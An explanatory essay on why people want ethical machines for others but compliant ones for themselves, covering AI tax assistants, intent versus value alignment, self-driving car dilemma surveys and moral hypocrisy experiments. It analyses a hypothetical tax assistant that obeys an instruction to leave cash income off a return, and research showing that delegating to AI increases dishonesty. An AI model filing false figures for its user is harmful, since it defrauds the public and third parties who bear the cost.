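# Wanting ethical machines for others but compliant machines for oneself

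## What it means to want an ethical machine

Many people say that machines should act for the common good, but prefer a machine that serves them when they own or use it. For example, a taxpayer may want every tax-filing assistant in the country to report income honestly, because honest taxpayers end up covering for the rest, yet want their own assistant to find savings without asking questions. Endorsing one kind of machine for people in general while preferring another for oneself is a *self-other asymmetry*. Researchers have looked for it mainly in surveys about self-driving cars and in experiments on cheating through AI, with mixed results.

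Tax assistants of this kind already exist. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, lists filling out tax forms among the jobs AI does for people. Business Today's *Using ChatGPT or Claude to file your IT return?* (2026) describes users in India who praise chatbots for simplifying their returns, and experts who worry about accuracy, privacy and compliance. Gaetano's *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros* (2026) reports that the US tax authority's preliminary guidelines call on firms to exercise due diligence over what AI produces.

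There is nothing wrong with wanting to save on taxes. The savings may come from a lawful deduction the taxpayer had overlooked, or from leaving cash income off the return. An assistant that asks no questions lets its owner avoid learning which it found. The wish for savings conflicts with the wish for an ethical machine only when the savings depend on a false return.

### Principals, agents and machine delegation

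In economics, a *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf a machine or another person acts, and an *agent* is the person or machine that carries out the principal's instructions. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this framework to AI, starting from familiar pairs such as employers and employees, or citizens and their elected representatives. The traditional worry is that the agent will serve the principal badly, because it may have aims of its own and the principal often cannot see what it is doing or judge its abilities before taking it on.

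The tax case raises a different worry, because the assistant may serve its principal very well while somebody else bears the harm. LaCroix argues that a system can pursue exactly the objective its designers intended, while the people who run it can see what it is doing, and still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of another. LaCroix is therefore willing to count the people a system affects as principals too.

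Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses "principal" in a narrower sense that makes the conflict easier to see. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, reserves the term for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic itself, businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should still consider other people's interests, though it doesn't take instructions from them. If Claude translates a conversation, the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the person on the other side is not. In the tax case, the taxpayer is the principal, the assistant is the agent, and the tax authority and everyone who depends on public money are third parties.

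*Machine delegation* means handing a task or decision to a software system that acts for the principal. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a wide range of decisions that people already leave to machines, including how to drive, where to invest and whom to hire or fire. A human agent may object to a request on moral grounds, as an accountant might when a client asks for help hiding income. Most people feel some discomfort at seeing themselves, or being seen, as having done wrong, and this discomfort is a *moral cost*. Köbis and colleagues argue that a human agent bears this cost and a machine does not. When software replaces the accountant, the client's own scruples may be the only restraint left, unless a developer has built one in.

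### Doing what the principal wants, and doing what is right

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for at least two different properties, and the tax assistant shows why it helps to keep them apart.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do" (*Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, 2018). In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave this the more specific name *intent alignment*. The definition is about motive, not skill. If an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. An aligned AI could also make moral mistakes. Christiano deliberately leaves the problem of working out what is right outside the definition, partly because it seemed less urgent and partly because it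 probably calls for quite different techniques.

*Value alignment* is the property of an AI that acts on sound ethical values, whatever its principal wants. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) shows how far this is from following orders by considering several possible targets for an AI, beginning with literal instructions and then the intentions behind them. Intentions are a better target, but a principal can intend something harmful or unethical. Better information will not necessarily help, because a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt others. The principal's real interests are also inadequate, because theft may be in a person's interest even though the person has no right to steal. Gabriel ends with values, meaning that the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. He treats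 the question of who decides that definition as the central difficulty.

A value-aligned machine would still take its principal's direction into account. To combine that direction with fixed limits, Gabriel points to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people are free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Most of what people ask of an assistant falls well within such limits.

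Suppose a taxpayer asks for a correct return, on time, with every lawful deduction claimed. An intent-aligned assistant and a value-aligned one would file the same return. But if the taxpayer earned cash from weekend repair work and tells the assistant to leave it out, the intent-aligned assistant leaves it out. It has understood the request and, by Christiano's definition, is still aligned. The value-aligned assistant would decline to file the false figure, though it could still prepare the rest of the form.

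An AI that does what its users want will act ethically as long as they want it to. If they care less about ethics when it conflicts with their own interests, the AI will follow their wishes just as faithfully, and obedience will no longer make it ethical. The limits would then have to come from a source other than the user, such as the developer or the law.

Christiano concedes that "what the principal wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". The taxpayer wants honest tax assistants but also wants a smaller bill, and which of these wishes an AI should treat as the taxpayer's intent is a separate question.

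### How one person can hold both wishes

A taxpayer who wants honest assistants for everybody and a pliable one at home is not necessarily confused. Both wishes make sense in a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each person gains by an act that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the standard definition. According to Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, two conditions must hold: each person does better by defecting than by cooperating, no matter what the others do, and yet all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. In symbols, take a group of N people, and let D(k) and C(k) be what a person gets from defecting and from cooperating when k of the others cooperate. The group faces a social dilemma if

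D(k) > C(k) for every k from 0 to N − 1, and C(N − 1) > D(0).

One of Dawes's examples comes from Eugene, Oregon, where the city asked residents to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. Each resident was better off driving, because a single car adds almost nothing to the smog and a cyclist breathes everyone else's exhaust. But they were all worse off if everyone drove than if everyone cycled.

Tax evasion in a hypothetical town illustrates this. Each of the town's 100 residents owes 100 dollars in tax, and every dollar paid funds services worth two dollars, shared equally among them. A resident who pays gets back only two dollars' worth of services from their own payment, so evading leaves them 98 dollars better off whatever the others do. But each resident gets services worth 200 dollars if everyone pays, and has only the 100 dollars they kept if everyone evades. An assistant that quietly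 evades tax therefore gains any single owner 98 dollars, but once the whole town has one, every owner is 100 dollars poorer than if everyone had paid.

A machine that serves its owner creates this kind of problem when the owner's gain comes with a larger loss spread over others. An assistant that saves someone an afternoon of form-filling doesn't, because it harms nobody. Dawes makes a similar contrast between herdsmen who ruin a shared pasture by each adding another animal and Adam Smith's butcher and baker, whose self-interest feeds other people. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) argued in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that self-driving cars do create the problem, because a car may have to choose between its own passenger and a larger number of pedestrians.

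But people also care about things other than external payoffs, including conscience and social norms. Dawes points out that many people would not rob a bank even if they were certain to get away with it, and that most people take the trouble to vote although a single ballot almost never decides anything. If evading would trouble a resident's conscience by more than 98 dollars' worth, that resident does not face a dilemma, even though the town's external payoffs form one. How well a wish for ethical machines holds up therefore depends on how strong people's conscience is relative to what they would gain, which has to be measured.

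### Four things a study can measure

"Wanting an ethical machine" can mean several things, and researchers who study it have measured at least four.

Wanting an ethical machine can mean making a *moral judgement* about its behaviour, such as whether it is wrong for a tax assistant to hide income. A person can make this judgement without imagining that they own the assistant, and it doesn't commit them to anything.

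Wanting an ethical machine can also mean wanting other people's machines to be ethical, such as wanting other taxpayers' assistants to report honestly. In a social dilemma, a selfish person would want this as much as a public-spirited one, since the evader in the invented town does best when the other 99 all pay. Approval of ethical machines for other people is therefore weak evidence of concern for them.

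A *purchase intention* is a person's answer when asked which assistant they would buy for themselves, the scrupulous one or the one that complies without question. It is the first of the three kinds of answer that can reveal a self-other asymmetry. The purchase is still imaginary, however, and the answer also depends on things other than ethics, such as the price or a general distrust of the product. In one of their car surveys, Bonnefon and colleagues collected all three kinds of answer from the same people. Participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car three times, based on how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other cars working that way, and how likely they were to buy one.

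The remaining measure is an *instruction given with money at stake*. Köbis and colleagues used a tax game for this, among other tasks. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then wrote instructions for an agent, human or machine, that would report their earnings. The experimenters took 35 per cent of the declared income and gave it to the Red Cross, while participants kept all undeclared income. A participant who earned a dollar therefore kept 65 cents if the agent declared all of it and the whole dollar if the agent declared nothing. The instructions showed what participants wanted when honesty cost them 35 cents on the dollar. The form of the instruction may matter too, since someone who only names a goal, such as profit, never has to ask explicitly for a lie.

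Moral judgements, wishes about other people's machines and purchase intentions are all *stated preferences*, what people say they want. A paid instruction gives a *revealed preference*, what people show they want through choices with real consequences. The paid instruction is better evidence of what people will actually ask their machines to do. Survey respondents give up nothing by favouring honesty, and they may want to look good to the researcher or to themselves. Even sincere respondents may be wrong about what they would do with real money at stake. With a paid instruction, people must give up the 35 cents to choose honesty, so their choice shows whether they put something else first.

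Paid choices are still hard to interpret. Gabriel notes that the same behaviour can fit many different sets of aims. The participant who declares everything may dislike lying, or may just like the Red Cross. The sums in such games are also small, and someone who is honest when 35 cents is at stake might not be when the stake is 3,500 dollars. Real tax returns also carry penalties, so a person who cheats in a game might never dare to cheat on one.

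A revealed preference does not settle what an AI ought to do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people click on links that do them no good and do not reflect their values. Gabriel adds that some preferences are malicious, and that people who have had little all their lives may have learned to want little. A taxpayer who pays to cheat has given good evidence of what they will tell an assistant to do next, but has not shown that their belief in honest tax assistants was insincere, much less that the assistant should comply.

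Revealed preferences also cover only the choices people actually face, so they are a poor guide to emergencies, as Gabriel observes. Experimenters can attach real money to a lie about taxes, but they can't make people actually choose between their own life and the lives of ten pedestrians, so researchers have had to ask people what they would want in that case.

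## Approving of self-sacrificing cars but wanting to buy self-protective ones

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys about a self-driving car that can save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. They compared a *utilitarian car*, which minimises deaths even if its passenger dies, with a *self-protective car*, which protects its passengers no matter how many others die. The 1,928 participants all lived in the United States and earned 25 cents each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Its users are not a representative sample of Americans. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an easy question about the scene they had just considered, usually about a tenth of the sample.

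### What people approved of and what they would buy

The first survey asked 182 people about a car with one passenger heading for ten pedestrians, and 76 per cent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill the ten. They then rated how cars ought to work on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median rating was 85. Slightly fewer, 67 per cent, expected manufacturers to build cars that minimise casualties.

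In the second survey (451 people), the researchers varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved and was already strong at five.

In the third survey (259 people), participants imagined themselves in the car, either alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when a relative was on board, but the average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 66). But when asked how likely they were to buy each car, on a scale of 1 to 100, they gave a median of 50 for the self-protective car and 19 for a utilitarian car that would sacrifice them and a family member. Since 50 is only about the middle of the scale, many of these people were not keen on either car.

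Imagining a relative in the car seems to affect people's choices a good deal. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper, notes that participants were more likely to buy the self-protective car when they imagined a family member riding with them. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the same graph as showing a slight preference for the utilitarian car among people who imagined riding alone. That is only a reading of a graph, but it is a reason not to attribute the gap between 19 and 50 entirely to selfishness, since some of it may come from parents and spouses who are unwilling to risk a family member's life.

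The researchers asked directly about other people's cars in only the fourth of the six surveys (267 people). Participants divided 100 points among different algorithms three times. An algorithm that kills the car's own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own purchase.

The researchers also included an algorithm that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten others. It received many points on all three questions, including the one about buying, so participants were willing to buy a car that kills one person to save ten when that person was someone else. A general dislike of self-driving cars, or of cars that swerve into people, therefore can't explain the drop from 50 to 33. This makes the fourth survey the best evidence of a self-other asymmetry among the six.

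The drop is still a matter of degree. In a 2017 commentary on the surveys, Rose Martin and colleagues describe the options as a utilitarian algorithm, a self-protective one and one that picks at random. With three options, an even split would give each 33 points. The typical participant therefore stopped favouring the self-sacrificing car when it would be their own, but did not reject it. Being comfortable with other people's utilitarian cars is also a weaker attitude than wanting other people to buy them.

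### Why each buyer gains and everybody loses

Bonnefon and colleagues called this pattern the signature of a social dilemma. To see why a car buyer would face one, imagine a country of a million people, each of whom owns a self-driving car and also walks. Each year, every car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of facing the crash from the first survey, in which it must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, so the country has ten such crashes a year. These crashes would kill ten passengers a year if the cars were utilitarian and 100 pedestrians if they were self-protective.

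The table gives one owner's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in chances per million.

| | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Own car is utilitarian | 10 | 110 |
| Own car is self-protective | 0 | 100 |

If everyone else has a utilitarian car, an owner who also buys one faces a risk of 10 in a million, all of it as a passenger. A self-protective car would remove that risk, because it would not kill its owner and nobody else's car would hit the owner on foot. If everyone else has a self-protective car, the owner already faces a risk of 100 in a million as a pedestrian, and a utilitarian car would add another 10. The self-protective car is safer for the owner in both cases. But if everyone buys one for this reason, everyone's risk is 100 in a million, ten times what it would be if they all bought utilitarian cars.

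In general, let p be the yearly chance that a car meets such a crash, m the number of pedestrians in its path, and s the share of other people's cars that are self-protective. An owner's risk is p + smp with a utilitarian car and smp with a self-protective one, so choosing self-protection always lowers the owner's risk by p. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is mp, compared with p if nobody does. The choice is therefore a social dilemma whenever the car would hit more than one pedestrian.

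The example counts only the owner's own survival. As in the tax example, conscience could outweigh the gain. It need not be very strong, because self-protection lowers the owner's risk by only 10 in a million, even with an assumed crash rate that is probably far too high.

### Why a law might cost lives

Governments often deal with social dilemmas by requiring everyone to cooperate. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of school vaccination rules, which some parents oppose to avoid a perceived risk to their own child. Their last two surveys tested whether people would accept a similar rule for cars.

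In the fifth survey (376 people), participants considered a human driver or an algorithm that could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice about equally moral whether a driver or an algorithm made it, with a median rating of 70. They were much less supportive of a law enforcing the sacrifice. Average agreement with such a law was below the midpoint of the scale in every version, although people were more willing to apply it to algorithms than to human drivers. Agreement was highest for algorithms that saved ten lives, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

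In the sixth survey, the researchers asked 393 people how likely they would be to buy a car with and without such a law. The median likelihood was 21 with the law and 59 without it. Participants also doubted that the government should regulate the sacrifice, even when they imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians.

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring utilitarian cars might kill more people than it saved. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90 per cent of traffic accidents, but if the law puts buyers off, people will keep driving themselves and having those accidents.

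Suppose dilemma crashes are a hundred times rarer than in the example above, so that the country has one every ten years. Making all the cars utilitarian would save nine lives a decade. Suppose also that human drivers kill 100 people a year there, and that self-driving cars would prevent 90 of those deaths. A law that delayed the switch to self-driving cars by a year would lead to 90 more deaths, as many as utilitarian programming would prevent in a century.

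The arithmetic is hard to dispute if dilemma crashes are rare, but the assumed delay is the weak point. The main evidence for it is the gap between 21 and 59, which comes from people imagining a purchase that nobody could make in 2015. The researchers warned that opinions held so early in a public issue might not last.

It is also unclear whether participants objected to the utilitarian car or to the government imposing it. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. They first let people choose among cars that save the most lives, save their occupants, save pedestrians or decide at random, then asked how likely people would be to buy a car if every car on sale followed the same rule. In both countries, people were less willing to buy under a single rule than when they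 could choose, a reluctance that proposals for a mandatory setting have to overcome. This reluctance could arise even if nobody minded regulation as such, because any single rule disappoints some buyers when they want different things. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest letting owners choose, which would probably sell more cars but leave the social dilemma in place.

### Imagining oneself as the pedestrian

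Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, suspected that the gap came from how the surveys described the crash. Participants had pictured themselves only inside the car, although people who buy cars are also pedestrians. In three experiments with 300 people each, some participants read that they were the passenger, and others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians.

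In the first experiment, participants divided an imaginary £50,000 between a utilitarian car, which swerves and kills its passenger, and a self-protective car, which stays on course and kills ten pedestrians. People who read that they were the passenger put about £20,000 on the utilitarian car and £30,000 on the self-protective one. People who read that they could be in either position put about £40,000 on the utilitarian car and £10,000 on the self-protective one.

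Some participants read about a stranger called Sam instead of themselves. When Sam was the passenger, with no mention that Sam might be a pedestrian, people spent about £10,600 more on the utilitarian car. People who imagined themselves as the passenger spent about £10,000 more on the self-protective one. The experiment that made the asymmetry disappear therefore also reproduced it under the original conditions. In a repeat with an unnamed stranger, people who imagined themselves as the passenger spent only about £6,000 more on the self-protective car. That group had roughly 75 people, and their answers varied widely, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. The reversal between stranger and self was large both times, and it appeared again in the third experiment, when the researchers asked how willing people were to buy and to ride in each car.

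Martin and colleagues recommend that carmakers remind customers that they are pedestrians too. This probably wouldn't work on an actual buyer. Everyone in the imaginary country above already knows that they are also pedestrians, and the self-protective car is still the safer one to buy, because a utilitarian car protects other pedestrians and not its owner. But in the experiment, the car whose programming people were choosing might have been the one about to hit them, so their choice was more like voting on a law for all cars than buying one.

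A selfish person might well vote for the utilitarian rule. If you are equally likely to be any of the eleven people in the crash, the utilitarian car gives you a 1 in 11 chance of dying and the self-protective car a 10 in 11 chance. Martin and colleagues say their scenario gave people even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, which would remove any selfish reason to prefer one car. But the text participants read didn't state any odds, so they may have noticed that ten of the eleven people were pedestrians.

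This makes the experiments more informative about regulation than about car buying. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Huang and colleagues asked people to choose between two laws purely out of self-interest. Participants had a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law made the car swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if it kept the car on course. They tended to choose the swerving law, which saved more people, and their later moral judgements shifted the same way. The public resistance that Bonnefon and colleagues recorded may therefore be partly due to asking people about the law while they imagined sitting in the car.

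### Passengers, pedestrians and bystanders

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) assigned people in Germany a role in a crash and asked what the car should do. In the first two experiments, 690 people took the part of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and the car had to sacrifice either one passenger or one, two, five or ten pedestrians. People in the passenger role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, but most of them accepted it when it would save several pedestrians. In the next two experiments, with 700 people, the choice was between one pedestrian and up to ten passengers. The pattern was similar, and most people in the pedestrian role would give up their own life to save several passengers.

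Participants might say this to look good. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment with 1,380 people, all in the role of a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. One group answered directly whether the car should kill the five passengers to save the pedestrian. Others saw a statement that it should, paired with a harmless one such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two or with both or neither. Since the researchers did not know anyone's birthday, they could not tell what any individual thought about the crash.

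The researchers could still work out the answer for the group. About 15.8 per cent of Germans are born in November or December, so if a share π of participants want the car to save them, the share who answer "both or neither" should be 0.158π + 0.842(1 − π). Solving for π gave 40.1 per cent, against 41.0 per cent among people who answered openly. The remaining 60 per cent or so apparently meant it when they said the car should let them die. The method removes the reason to impress a researcher, but not a person's wish to think well of themselves. The study also tested pedestrians' judgements, whereas the 2015 surveys found the reluctance in passengers' purchases.

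*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark. The first set one passenger's life against one pedestrian's, and 32 per cent of people in the passenger role chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 23 per cent in the pedestrian role. About two-thirds of people in the passenger role still chose their own death.

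This is hard to reconcile with the second of the 2015 surveys, where only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing a passenger for one pedestrian. Frank and colleagues found that it didn't matter which victim the car was already heading for. The results may differ because their pictures showed the pedestrian on a crossing. In their final study, a Danish laboratory experiment with 128 people, the odds that participants would sacrifice a pedestrian were more than three times as high if the pedestrian had walked out against a red light. People seem to care about who has the right of way as well as how many die.

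In the first study, people who had to answer within about five seconds killed the pedestrian 22 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for those who had up to half a minute. If self-protection were a reflex that people correct on reflection, those with less time should have killed the pedestrian more often.

Many of these experiments also force people to choose a victim. Takaguchi and colleagues mention a study in which participants could instead ask the car to treat both groups equally, and about 40 per cent did so. The headline figures may overstate how strongly people support the utilitarian car, because the only alternative offered is usually worse.

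Virtual reality comes a little closer to the experience of a crash. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people steer a simulated car and sometimes gave them the option of sacrificing themselves. Participants generally spared as many people as they could. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, report a "surprisingly high willingness" to die for others, but they were further examining the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent confirmations. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a December 2025 review, suggests that engineers can put more trust in such data because the setting is more lifelike. Participants still knew, however, that they were in no physical danger.

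In the role experiments, people seem less selfish than the phrase "protect me at all costs" implies. But the third of the 2015 surveys had already found that people approved of the sacrifice while imagining themselves in the car. They were reluctant when they thought about buying such a car, and few later researchers asked about that.

### Buyers outside the United States

Purchase studies from other countries disagree. In the UK, most of the people Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed wanted to buy a car that would save the most lives or their own family members. In Japan, participants preferred a car that would save pedestrians. That preference puts strangers ahead of the people in the car, the reverse of what the 2015 surveys would lead us to expect. Both samples were volunteers from online work platforms, so they are poor guides to national opinion, but they show that the stated preference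 for self-protective cars is not universal.

Evidence from China is mixed. Takaguchi and colleagues summarise a survey of 580 people there by Liu and Liu, who found no clear moral preference between saving the most lives and saving the occupants, but a greater willingness to pay for a car that saves its occupants. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about a car whose brakes fail as five pedestrians appear ahead. Of these, 56 per cent would design a utilitarian car, but only 44 per cent would buy one. This gap resembles the American one, but the "egoist" car, which puts its owner first, was no more popular, as 39 per cent would design it and 42 per cent would buy it.

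The clear favourite was a hybrid, which 84 per cent would design and 77 per cent would buy. The hybrid protects its owner whenever the owner's life is at risk, and saves the larger group when the choice is only between pedestrians. In the crash that Bonnefon and colleagues described, it would do exactly what the self-protective car does. Many people who rejected the egoist car therefore accepted one that would kill the same pedestrians for the same reason, as long as it saved the larger group when its owner was not at risk. Sui always presented the hybrid last, after three less appealing options, which may have made it more attractive. Even so, the result does not fit a simple self-other asymmetry, because people were at least as ready to design this car for everyone as to buy it for themselves.

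### Rare crashes and uncertain outcomes

Some critics, whose case Gill (2021) sets out in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, think the question is a distraction. They argue that crashes that force a choice between two deaths are extremely rare, that a car's sensors could hardly recognise one, and that a car that is out of control can't reliably carry out a decision. In real traffic, they add, nobody knows in advance who will die. Bonnefon and colleagues conceded in 2016 that their scenarios left out uncertainty. Their example was a car that could avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall. The car's passenger is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the motorcyclist is to survive a collision with the car.

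Bonnefon and colleagues later replied that the dilemma does not require a dramatic crash. The original trolley problem is a puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In their *statistical trolley problem*, a car distributes small risks all the time, for example through how much room it leaves between itself and cyclists on one side and other vehicles on the other. Suppose that driving closer to the cyclists results in one fewer passenger death and three more cyclist deaths a year across a whole fleet. Nobody has chosen a victim, but each owner would be slightly safer in the car that drives closer to the cyclists.

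This reply defends the ethical problem, but not necessarily the survey findings, because people may be less self-protective about small risks than about certain death. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) offer some evidence for this difference in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. In virtual reality, 184 people watched a car with two people inside approach two pedestrians. When the car could swerve into a parked van, nearly everyone, whatever their role, preferred that it endanger its occupants. When it could only swerve towards a cliff, support for endangering the occupants fell to about half, and people in the passenger role were much less willing than the others. In a second study, which used simple animations and replaced the cliff with a freight train, people in different roles broadly agreed about what a self-driving car should do and differed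 mainly over human drivers.

Takaguchi and colleagues also list a simulator study of 40 people in which passengers made more altruistic choices when their own chance of survival was higher. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* argues that this factor is critically important and that experimenters have mostly neglected it. If most of a car's decisions involve small risks, its passengers may object to altruistic choices much less than dilemmas about certain death suggest.

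Crashes that force a choice between passenger and pedestrian can keep people from buying self-driving cars, even if such crashes are rare. Gill surveyed 1,006 American adults and 672 students, who rated this choice as a more important obstacle to self-driving cars than any of the technical, legal or other ethical problems, including bad weather, liability and privacy. Carmakers seem to know the subject is sensitive. According to Sui, Mercedes-Benz said that its cars would put their passengers first. Gill describes a manufacturer that made such a statement, quickly denied it, and suggested that it would adopt whatever solution was legally acceptable.

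### Imaginary purchases and robotaxis

All the answers in these studies are stated preferences. The researchers gave participants small fixed sums, course credit or entries in a prize draw, regardless of their choices. The £50,000 in the perspective experiments was imaginary, and participants had to spend all of it. Researchers who study ethical shopping have long had the same problem with hypothetical answers. Real incentives would help with part of this problem. For example, an experimenter could sell people rides with particular safety settings at different prices. Games in which people program cars to cooperate for money measure something else.

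It is hard to tell in which direction the survey answers are biased. Participants may exaggerate their readiness to die for strangers. They may also exaggerate their reluctance to buy the car, because the researcher has just described in detail how it might kill them, and a car dealer probably wouldn't. The safest conclusion from the 2015 surveys is that the same people who rated the utilitarian car equally for morality and for other people's use rated it lower as a purchase for themselves. It is unknown how many of them would refuse to buy it in practice.

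Many passengers will never choose between buying a self-sacrificing car and a self-protective one, because they will ride in driverless taxis instead. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Baidu runs a similar service in China. The operator decides in advance how its cars will balance risks between passengers and other road users, and passengers usually can't find out what it decided.

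The social dilemma changes when people hire self-driving taxis instead of buying cars, because a passenger who can't tell a utilitarian taxi from a self-protective one can't reward the company that runs the self-protective one. A company also has reasons to care about pedestrians that a private buyer may lack, since it can face lawsuits and lose its permission to operate when its cars hit people. But if one company advertised that its taxis always put passengers first, people would again be tempted to choose the self-protective car each time they booked a ride.

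The nearest evidence on passengers comes from two of the experiments above. When Martin and colleagues asked about riding in a car as well as buying one, people preferred to ride in the self-protective car if they imagined only the passenger's position, but in the utilitarian one if they considered both positions. Frank and colleagues moved the imaginary passenger from the front seat to the back, where robotaxi passengers usually sit. Among people in the passenger role, the share who would sacrifice the pedestrian rose from 18 to 45 per cent, although the car drove itself in both cases. The groups had only about 50 people each, but the researchers' explanation is plausible: people hold whoever sits in the driver's seat partly responsible for what the car does, even if that person has no control over it.

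## Appearing moral while avoiding the cost

The car surveys can't distinguish people who sincerely approve of self-sacrifice from people who just enjoy giving the admirable answer. In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Batson began testing for *moral hypocrisy*, the motive to appear moral, to others or to oneself, while avoiding the cost of being moral. He gave people a small but real reason to be unfair in private, along with an easy way to look fair. He contrasted moral hypocrisy with *moral integrity*, the motive to uphold a moral principle for its own sake.

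If hypocrisy is common, ethical machines could have wide public support that disappears as soon as a machine's ethics put its owner at a disadvantage.

### A coin behind closed doors

Each participant in Batson's experiments had to assign one task to themselves and the other to a stranger, who was in fact fictitious. One task came with a chance to win $30 in a raffle. The other was dull and earned nothing. Participants decided alone, behind a closed door, and believed they would never meet the stranger and that the stranger would not know anyone had chosen.

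*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three small studies of this kind with 80 female students. In the first, the researchers did not mention morality, and 16 of 20 participants took the good task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, by the philosopher Maureen Sie (2015), says that people who took the good task rated the morality of their choice at an average of 4.4 on a nine-point scale, while those who gave it away averaged 8.4.

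In the second study, the researchers told participants that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and supplied a coin. Nobody had to use it. Ten of the 20 flipped the coin, and nine of those ten took the good task. If all ten had obeyed a fair coin, the probability of nine or more winning would have been

P(9 or 10 wins) = (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1.1 per cent.

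Some of the people who flipped the coin almost certainly ignored the result. About five should have won the good task honestly, so roughly four of the five likely losers took it anyway. The people who didn't flip were just as selfish, but according to Sie, they rated the morality of their choice at 3.56, compared with 7.11 among those who flipped.

The third study replaced the coin with the experimenter's assignment, which participants could accept or overrule. They were more likely to accept it when it gave them the good task.

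### Labels, a mirror and electric shocks

In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) labelled the two sides of the coin so that people could not decide after it landed that heads meant the good task. People who flipped it still took the good task more than half the time. The researchers then hung a mirror in the room, on the theory that people who see themselves are more likely to compare their behaviour with their own standards. In front of the mirror, people who flipped the coin took the good task only half the time, as expected from a fair coin. The researchers concluded that people usually protect their self-image by avoiding that comparison, not by misreading the coin.

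When nobody had mentioned fairness beforehand, the mirror instead tended to make participants adjust their standards to match their behaviour. Several said that the most moral choice was to take the good task themselves.

Sie describes two further versions. In one, participants learned that poor performance could bring electric shocks. Only 30 per cent flipped the coin, and everyone took the good task. In the other, participants expected the stranger to find out how they had divided the tasks. 80 per cent flipped the coin, but they were no more likely to give the good task away.

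Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, tested two innocent explanations and found no support for either. One was that people misused the coin because social standards were not prominent enough in their minds. The other was that the flippers' average self-rating was high only because it included honest winners. The researchers secretly watched the coin to identify the people who had cheated. Sie reports that these people still rated their choice at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who took the good task without flipping.

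### A larger repeat, and whether anyone did wrong

These groups were tiny, so a larger repeat is useful. *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (Defever, 2016), a master's thesis, used Batson's own materials with 161 students in Michigan. Of the 81 who flipped the labelled coin, 57 took the good task, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. About 40 should have won the flip, so roughly 17 of the 41 likely losers overrode the coin. That is about two in five, compared with four in five in 1997.

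Defever also filmed the flips. Honest winners who kept the good task rated the morality of their decision at 7.71, cheats at 5.06 and people who took the task without flipping at 4.32. So much of the higher moral rating among flippers came from honest winners, contrary to the 2002 result. Mirrors made no difference. Flippers took the good task 68 per cent of the time without a mirror, 73 per cent with one and 70 per cent when surrounded by mirrors. The 1999 mirror result, the best evidence that people become fair once they have to look at themselves, may have been due to chance in a small sample.

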